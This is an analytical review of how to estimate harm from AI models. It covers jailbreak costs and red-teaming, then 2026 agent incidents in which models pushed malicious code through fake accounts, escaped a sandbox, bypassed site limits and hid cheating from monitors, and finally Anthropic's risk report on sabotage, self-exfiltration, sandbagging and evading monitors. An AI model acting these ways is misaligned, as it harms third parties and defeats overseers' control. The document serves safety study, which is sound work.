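Phi-4's p for the original wording is close to one in a million, the value used in the rate-limit example. But someone who found the worst rewording would have an 88% chance of getting a harmful answer within ten tries, and no commercially tolerable rate limit would prevent that. Rate limits are therefore much better at reducing rare accidents than at stopping a person who has found a wording that works.

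An estimate of expected harm should average p over the requests that people send, including those with the worst wordings. In this example, the average would depend almost entirely on how often people use wordings like those. The smallest estimates are the least certain, because the researchers checked their method against samples of 10,000 answers, which are too few to confirm a probability of one in a million. The method requires access to a model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

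Testing each request once can also hide differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers sampled one answer to each. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

### Are the requests and the red team realistic?

The uplift model depends heavily on E(r), which depends on which requests the developer tests. The speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* reported that breaking one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer that tested only those biological requests would overestimate the evasion time for other harms by a factor of about 30.

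Clymer and colleagues want experts to write requests for every stage of the pathway, in the proportions that a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards must not see these requests. Testers may reword a request or split it into innocent-looking parts, since only the information they end up with counts. This answers much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that attackers can hide their purpose. Clymer and colleagues concede that a harm with many routes is difficult to cover, so they suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work, on the theory that attackers who fail at these will fail at the rest. But their evidence that a set of requests is representative is expert judgment, which is hard for an outsider to check.

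The red team also has to be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. The hypothetical developer hires contractors who have a record of breaking safeguards and own no shares in the company, and pays them bonuses for succeeding. It also rewards members of the public who report jailbreaks. Testers have an advantage over real attackers, who need particular answers in a particular order, because they can attempt the easiest requests first. If the red team is still too weak, the error can be large. In the example, if real novices needed one extra day per request instead of two, the uplift would triple from 250 to 750 units.

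Professional testers are probably better at breaking safeguards than the average novice, but a novice may not need any skill if someone else publishes a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute had found one in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The effort required had risen sharply in some areas. For biological misuse, experts needed about 40 times as long to break one model as they did to break another released six months earlier. To account for published jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could.

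More recently, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own automated tools. Finding one cost under $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Clymer and colleagues' novice can have almost $30,000, which would cover $14,000. But $14,000 is only a lower bound, and most novices would lack FAR.AI's tools.

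These differences between products also affect the baseline. FAR.AI expects attackers who are refused by one model to try others. If a competitor's poorly protected assistant already gave novices as much help as the one in the example, harm without the new assistant would be 600 units instead of 350, and the uplift would be zero. The developer's safety case would become stronger because a competitor had been careless. Zero correctly measures the harm this release adds, but if every developer reasons this way, each can truthfully report little uplift while the total harm remains high.

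### What happens when safeguards stop working

A test before release can't show how well safeguards will work a year later, after many more people have tried to break them. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies. It doesn't release an assistant whose estimated uplift is above T, keeps the red team working throughout the deployment, and corrects any dangerous trend within one month. A correction could be a better classifier or, in an extreme case, restricted access.

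Clymer and colleagues call the one-month window arbitrary, but they show how a developer could check it by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attack even with full help. A month would be much too long if an attacker could do large-scale harm within days of getting the right answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

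The month starts when the developer notices the problem, while the three months start when the jailbreak appears. If attackers kept a jailbreak secret for ten weeks, the developer would have less than a month left. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems doubtful once news of it spreads.

Developers can sometimes act faster than this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended all access to Fable on the day the June export controls took effect. But it did so under a government order, so the episode is better evidence that a developer can shut down a product quickly than that it would choose to. The classifier Anthropic added before restoring access also flagged more harmless coding requests.

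The claim that safeguards will stay in place has the weakest support. Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own procedural commitments and the judgment that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A developer can keep its commitments and still change its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August to reduce false alarms. After such a change, a developer would need to rerun the tests before relying on the old value of E(r).

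The judgment about outsiders looks weak for the most capable models, because Anthropic warns that a determined state would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5 without its safeguards. If novices had a stolen copy of the example assistant, the estimate would be the helpful-only model's 3,200 units, and the developer could not patch or withdraw the copy. A state would have far more skill and money than a novice, so the harm model gives no estimate of the harm a state could do.

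## Agent incidents of 2026 and the limits that followed

Clymer and colleagues' safety case is about people who want to do harm and use an assistant to get better at it. In three incidents that became public between July and October 2026, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took harmful or forbidden actions to complete tasks that staff had given them, though nobody was trying to do harm.

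### Why permissions matter more for agents

A chatbot's harmful answer has no effect until someone acts on it, and that person may lack the skill or change their mind. An agent's action takes effect as soon as it runs. For example, an agent that presses the submit button on a real government website may start an official process, while the same action on a practice copy of the site does nothing.

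For an agent, N in the expected-harm formula grows with the length of the task, because an agent that works for a day takes far more actions than one that works for a minute. N also depends on which websites, accounts and machines the agent can reach, so a permission limit can rule out a whole kind of harm even if nobody knows the model's disposition, p. Companies that run chatbots have no comparable control, because they can't limit what users do with the text they get.

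### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced models can do, including how much they could help a hacker. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI asked agents in July to find a protected piece of data in a small simulated network. It ran this challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the internet on so that the agents could download tools.

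In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor built to watch the agents as they worked, so its monitoring prevented nothing in the first three days. A volunteer's caution stopped the malicious code and, like the email scanner in the phishing example, was part of neither the model nor its deployment.

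All seven models had internet access during testing, so the differences between them are some evidence about their dispositions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models never did in their 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

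The task itself also pushed agents toward breaking the rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, which made the challenge very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, because AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The incident therefore shows both a disposition and wide exposure. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without internet access, but most of the other models left real people alone even when they had it.

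AISI's response changes only the environment the models run in. It is adding finer network controls, which lower N, and monitoring that can block an action during a run, which raises b. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, which should lower p without changing the weights, because p depends on the situation as well as the model.

### What changed the attack rate in the replays

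To find out why Mythos 5 attacked, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at AISI with changes. Their method had four steps:

1. They took the summary of its own work that Mythos 5 was using just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents write such summaries when a task grows too long for the model to process at once.
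2. They edited in up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the responses of websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

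With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning because the model's invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue the task.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The rate might be lower in practice, because operators usually put such rules in the system prompt or the user's request. Still, a written rule lowers p only as far as the model obeys it, while a permission limit such as a blocked network connection lowers N whatever the model decides.

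Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They turned off the cyber classifiers in every run, so the results describe the trained models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not going ahead in other runs |
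|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it couldn't. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse in a deployment with fewer obstacles. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it can process.

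The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer models. If the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, their p in ordinary use is higher than the p in the table. Awareness can also make the measured p too high. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet.

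There is some direct evidence that training helps. In September, Anthropic published its analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training.

The same analysis also includes a test in which the newer models improved much less. In an Anthropic hacking challenge that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the rate of harmful actions therefore fell by a factor of 200 in AISI's scenarios but by a factor of less than 3 in Anthropic's. The two tests counted different actions, and the 0.3% is a single run out of 300, but chance alone cannot explain so large a gap. The ratio between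 two models' rates can depend on the situation almost as much as the rates themselves do.

### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than in the earlier hacking incidents.

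These cases matter because the tasks were ordinary. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases that Anthropic described in detail arose in work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a disposition of the model, and Claude could act on it because it had access to live websites.

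Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded with a permission limit, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the Korean summary, the suspension applies to all internal evaluations until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. While the limit holds, N for harm to real websites is zero in those evaluations.

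The limit does not change p, and it covers only evaluations. It does not cover Anthropic employees' use of Claude for their own work, or the web browsing that customers' agents do every day. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating clearly which targets and actions each task allowed. But customers often give agents vague tasks, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers.

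Cutting off web access also makes p harder to measure, because evaluators then have to simulate websites, and the AISI replays show how often models suspect a simulation. The limit prevents harm during testing but may leave the developer with a worse estimate of how the model will behave after release.

A list of incidents also isn't enough to calculate p, which requires the number of chances as well. After its earlier hacking incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents involving seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million would make p meaninglessly small, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Only 9.2 million passed the first scan, which looked for signs such as web addresses, and many of those may not have had a live connection either.

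### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access and monitored what the model did. OpenAI paused access after several failures that its tests had not predicted.

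In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had been told to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's rules said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem and got around a security check that had blocked it.

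The sandbox failure complicates the idea that a permission limit lowers N for every model. The same restrictions had been enough for models that stopped at the first obstacle, but this model kept trying, so its disposition affected how many chances it had to do harm. AISI's agents, by contrast, never tried to break out of the sandbox and used internet access that AISI had given them.

OpenAI changed both the model and its surroundings before it restored limited access:

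| Change | Where it was made | Effect on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training to remember instructions during long runs | In the weights | Lowers p |
| A monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it | Outside the weights | Raises b |
| Better ways for users to inspect and control a run | Outside the weights | Raises b if users step in |

The new monitor reviews whole runs because a series of actions can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. The older controls mostly approved or blocked single actions. When the monitor pauses a run, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. b therefore partly measures how carefully users check these alerts.

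OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement. It says only that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions when it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It cautions that a replay won't always reproduce the original misbehavior, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstructed situations are imperfect. Without rates of misbehavior for the old and new weights, each with and without the monitor, nobody can tell how much of the reduction in harm came from training.

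OpenAI rated every action the monitor missed as low severity. In one, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to shut down on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated this as minor because nothing happened, it measured the outcome rather than the risk. An estimate of s should include what the command would usually do. Permissions also helped by confining the possible damage to one machine.

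OpenAI wrote in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. This is encouraging, but access was still limited, so the low count could reflect a small N as well as a lower p or a higher b. The behavior that led to the pause came mostly from the model's disposition. Few people were using the model then, but each run was so long that they still gave it many chances to misbehave.

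### Do tests without safeguards overstate the risk?

AISI cautioned that its test conditions do not reflect how developers offer these models to the public. In a September analysis that supports this view, Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three of its own main incidents. Another classifier, which blocks dangerous actions when Claude works autonomously in products such as Claude Code, would have blocked two. Anthropic also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. By this argument, using Mythos 5's 21% or 60% as the rate for a commercial product would greatly overestimate the harm.

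That is correct for customers of Fable, but three incidents are too few to estimate b. A classifier that caught only half of such cases would still catch all three one time in eight. The cyber classifiers block hacking tasks in general. They would have blocked these attacks, but probably the authorized exercises too, so they are little help to a security company that needs an agent for such work.

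Those are the companies with access to Mythos 5, which comes without Fable 5's classifiers, as iTnews pointed out in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A company that gave Mythos 5 an open internet connection would be running something close to AISI's configuration. AISI's own test was also a deployment of this kind, and it affected real people.

The other reply is that these tests show what happens when a safeguard fails. Anthropic makes this point about its own models. It believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also writes that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail." The instructions in those tests said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, so the permission limit was stated but not enforced.

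Several safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning included an argument that its surroundings were simulated. This argument led the model to act and also misled the monitor, so the failures were correlated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions during a run, caught these behaviors reliably.

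### When a permission limit sometimes fails

AISI (2026) concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That is a good rule for designing these environments, but an estimate of expected harm should also allow for the chance that an environment's limits fail.

Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 difficult hacking exercises and that its block on internet access fails in 1% of them. The published rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 give these numbers of harmful runs:

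| Source of the rates | Internet access | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's scenarios (60% and 0.3%) | Open | 6,000 | 30 |
| AISI's scenarios | Blocked in 99% of runs | 60 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic's challenge (80% and 30%) | Open | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Anthropic's challenge | Blocked in 99% of runs | 80 | 30 |

At AISI's rates, switching to the newer model and leaving the internet open would lead to 30 harmful runs, while keeping Mythos 5 and blocking the internet would lead to 60. At Anthropic's rates, the switch alone would lead to 3,000 harmful runs and the block alone to 80. Whether the newer model or the block prevents more harmful runs therefore depends on which test better represents the developer's real tasks. Both tests used unusually difficult or impossible challenges, so ordinary work should produce far fewer harmful runs with either model.

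The 1% failure rate is also an assumption, and OpenAI's sandbox shows that it can rise with a more persistent model. A developer that measured the rate with last year's model would need to measure it again for a newer one.

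## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misaligned models

The agents in the summer's incidents did little lasting damage, but the same dispositions could do far more inside an AI company, where agents write much of the code and help build the next models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, estimates that risk. It gives a single rating but supports it with separate claims about Anthropic's models and the safeguards around them, so a reader can work out how much the rating depends on each.

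### What the report estimates

Anthropic considers the threat of a model that uses its access to an organization's systems to tamper with those systems or with the organization's decisions, in a way that its developers never intended and that makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic excludes misuse, honest mistakes and careless code. A refusal or a classifier can keep a model from helping a person misuse it, but when the danger starts with the model, there may be no malicious request to refuse.

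Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could sandbag (deliberately do poor work) on safety research in general, or sabotage particular safety projects. It could help later models misbehave by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

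The estimate covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable one called Model 2. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and doesn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Most of the argument is about Anthropic's own staff using these models, so the rating applies to a deployed system.

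Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a computation that a model performs in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The same weights can therefore be aligned in one setting and misaligned in another. This definition is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety than one might expect from a company that relies heavily on training.

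### How the claims combine

Anthropic defines risk as the catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned computations after its safeguards have prevented what they can. It considers three types of misalignment. Known misalignment is any that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, occurring on such a broad range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing, or context-dependent, with triggers narrow enough for tests to miss. The total over the three types is:

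R = Σₖ Pₖ × Hₖ × Uₖ

P is the probability that the models have misalignment of type k, H is the catastrophic harm it would cause with no safeguards, and U is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. U plays the same role as 1 − b in the earlier formula for expected harm. Five of the report's eight claims fill in these terms or say that one of them is small:

| Type of misalignment | Claim about the models | Claim about the safeguards |
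|---|---|---|
| Known | Claim 2: the expected harm is low | Claim 5: safeguards will likely prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown and pervasive | Claim 3: it is very unlikely to exist | Claim 6: safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Claim 4: the expected harm is low | Claim 5 again |

Claim 1, which supports all the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to assess and control them. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are a sufficient list of threats. Claim 8 is that misalignment someone creates on purpose, for example by tampering with training data, poses little risk.

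The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic supports Claim 2 by arguing that the misbehavior it has seen came from models trying to do well at a task and showed no sign of a hidden aim.

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behavior was easy to spot. Anthropic also examined the new models' training for anything likely to cause misalignment, and it tested the finished models' behavior. The case for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, since rare triggers are harder to find. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Claim 4 is probably true but that the argument for it rests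 on little more than Anthropic's experience so far.

### What remains without the safeguards

The claims use words such as "unlikely" and "low", but invented numbers can show how they interact:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented | Expected harm with safeguards | Expected harm without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 5 | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 1% | 1,000 | 60% | 6 | 10 |
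| Unknown and context-dependent | 10% | 50 | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | | **8** | **20** |

Dropping all credit for safeguards raises the total from 8 to 20. An error in Claim 3 could raise it much further. If the probability of pervasive misalignment were 10% instead of 1%, the total would be 62 even with every safeguard in place. The exact figures aren't meaningful, but Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment than in those against the other types. For pervasive misalignment, the rating depends mostly on a claim about the model.

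Without Claims 5 and 6, the rating would rest on Claims 1 to 4, plus the two claims that nothing important lies outside them. But some of the evidence for those claims also comes from monitoring. Anthropic infers that earlier models had no severe misalignment partly because nobody saw any while using them, which is good evidence only if someone was looking. Part of the case for Claim 8 is that a saboteur would have trouble getting past the monitoring. An analyst who wants to credit the model only with what is in its weights may therefore still need the deployment's logs to find out what is there.

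### Monitoring and blocking inside Anthropic

Anthropic does most of its monitoring after agents have acted. According to Mowshowitz, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 reads everything that agents write in the most common agent tools, including their reasoning, for most of Anthropic's staff. Another monitor, based on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts, and covers a quarter of the exchanges in common coding tools where an action might have a significant effect. Elsewhere Anthropic mostly samples 5% or less of the activity, and it logs some activity without monitoring it.

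The monitors check for deception of users, sabotage, weakened security, attempts to reduce oversight and anything else that could contribute to the eight pathways. A further stage filters out common false alarms and summarizes the rest. Researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week.

In Anthropic's tests, the monitors themselves mostly did very well. The filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also threw out real cases, including most of them in two of the tests. Some filtering is unavoidable, because if nearly all of the 50 weekly cases are false alarms, researchers would have more than 9,000 to read without it. But an estimate of harm should use the detection rate after filtering. If a monitor flags 95% of real cases and the filter keeps 40% of those, a person sees 38% of the real cases.

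A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also attacked the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. None was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about, which is only partly reassuring. Anthropic concedes that a model that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name the ones the company was worried about. If they answered honestly, this is evidence that they don't know about those weaknesses.

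Other safeguards act before harm occurs. Anthropic restricts access to the weights, runs training and tests in sandboxes, has Opus 4.8 review changes to code, and uses sandboxes and blocking classifiers when staff run agents. It acknowledges that a sandbox may be misconfigured, and it doesn't expect the classifiers to stop a capable, determined model.

### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

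Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered a similar threat under the name "sabotage". In an April update about Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but didn't consider them a significant danger at that level of capability. In August it raised the rating to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

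Those incidents came to light after July 15, so the higher rating reflects new evidence about Anthropic's models and monitors rather than a change Anthropic had made to them. At the end of August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The direct reason for the new rating, though, was that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had chosen "low" out of caution. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's test of Mythos 5. It had also become less sure that its experiments with deliberately misaligned models were a good guide, after failures at OpenAI led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The change of rating is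 therefore poor evidence that Mythos 5 has a worse disposition than Mythos Preview, or that the monitors became less effective.

Mowshowitz doubts that the overall risk could ever have been rated "very low", because Claim 8 rates one part of it as "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He leans towards "medium", but notes that these words have no strict definitions, so the disagreement may be partly about vocabulary.

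The same report also downgraded Anthropic's February verdict on biological weapons, and the cause of this change was clearer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that covered contractors' use of Claude. Anthropic changed its estimate because this safeguard had been missing. The change did not require any new finding about the model's weights.

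### When detection comes too late

A monitor that reviews activity afterwards may send an alert too late, as with the leaked contract in the email example. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "risk mitigation" to mean measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. An alert that comes too late for anyone to act on doesn't count as mitigation under this definition.

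Anthropic's answer depends on whether staff could reverse the harm. For most reversible harm from internal use, it argues in four steps:

1. A misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where the monitors are looking.
3. The monitors would probably flag at least one.
4. Staff would then probably be able to limit the harm.

If monitors have a 10% chance of alerting a researcher to each attempt, the chance of at least one alert over 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. On average, the first alert comes at the tenth attempt. This may be soon enough if the model is slowly corrupting research that people can redo. But if a single attempt does all the damage, the monitors have at most a 10% chance of preventing it.

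The 96% figure also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. If the monitors don't recognize a particular kind of sabotage, 30 attempts are no more likely to be caught than one. Mowshowitz adds that dangerous misbehavior might not stand out, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehavior.

The report makes a separate argument about sandbagging because it may consist of many slightly worse pieces of work with no obvious violation in any of them. Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that staff would probably notice it. Mowshowitz agrees about deliberate sandbagging, at least over time, but not about models that do poor work because they lack motivation.

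For irreversible harm, Anthropic focuses on two pathways, a model copying itself out of the company or continuing to run inside it without permission. It argues that it would probably detect either and limit the damage. Blocking measures matter more here than the monitors' average detection rate, because a blocked transfer doesn't need to be reversed. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he sees no reason to assume that an escaped copy of Model 2 would do little harm.

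Anthropic's record on detecting incidents quickly is mixed at best. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office said that one of the hacking incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that another happened in January and was discovered only in August, after a first search had missed it. Both happened during evaluations, so they don't measure how quickly Anthropic would notice trouble in its staff's everyday use of agents. But they are a reason to ask for measured response times before giving the monitors much credit under Claim 5.

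### A model's abilities affect its monitors

The formula for R treats U, the share of harm that monitors miss, as a separate number, but U depends partly on the model being monitored. Anthropic's monitors rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, and they run on older Claude models that are less capable than Mythos 5. A new model that is better at hiding its intentions would raise U even if the monitors stayed the same.

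METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who posed as a misaligned model inside Anthropic and got past its monitors with modest effort. According to the report, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. This finding supports Anthropic's position for models that have to plan in writing. It also means the monitors' value depends on Claim 1, which is a claim about the model.

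This dependence is most serious for unknown pervasive misalignment, because a model with that problem must already have passed Anthropic's tests. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 misaligned models, 100 are good at hiding their misalignment. Testing catches 95% of the poor hiders and 20% of the good ones, so 45 poor hiders and 80 good hiders get through. Assume also that monitors prevent 80% of the harm from poor hiders and 10% from good ones, and that each model would otherwise do equal harm. The monitors then prevent 73% of the harm across all 1,000 models, but only 35% across the 125 that passed the tests.

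Anthropic partly allows for this. It calls prevention "likely" in Claim 5 but only "somewhat likely" in Claim 6, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz thinks even "somewhat likely" is too generous, because people have probably done little about misalignment that nobody has detected.

Claim 1 also needs fresh evidence for each new model. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. The August value of U may therefore be too low for Mythos 5.1, although these results don't show that it would hide anything.

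A monitor can change the model's behavior too. The report describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek reward on its tasks. When researchers told the model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override its monitor. It still looked fairly well aligned in settings with no sign of a reward or a grader. Tests without a monitor may therefore not show how a model is disposed to act when it is monitored.

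Developers can create the same problem by using what monitors find to train the next model. Training might remove the misbehavior, or it might teach the model to keep misbehavior out of its reasoning. In the second case, the developer would see fewer alerts and conclude that P had fallen when U had risen. Mowshowitz considers this a serious risk and notes that Anthropic's report discloses substantial grading pressure on its models' reasoning during training.

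### Limitations and outside review

Anthropic lists four main limitations of its argument. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and dispositions may change suddenly as models get larger. They may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment may also be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. All four limitations concern the models, and the report covers the limits of the monitors in an appendix. This fits Anthropic's argument, in which errors about the models can also undermine the safeguards.

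These uncertainties affected how Anthropic deployed Model 2. The company reviewed the model before staff could use it widely, but the review was short and most of the evidence came from earlier versions of the weights. Anthropic therefore began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can ask for an external review of the report but had not done so when Anthropic published it. The report includes a review by Claude, which is hardly an independent reviewer. Claude did raise the useful concern that Anthropic might be training its models to do well on its own alignment tests.

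In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR as questioning the report's methodology. Reviewers working only from a report can't check how often the monitors miss something, though they can judge whether the report's conclusions follow from its claims.

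Anthropic gave METR much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its review of a different section, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

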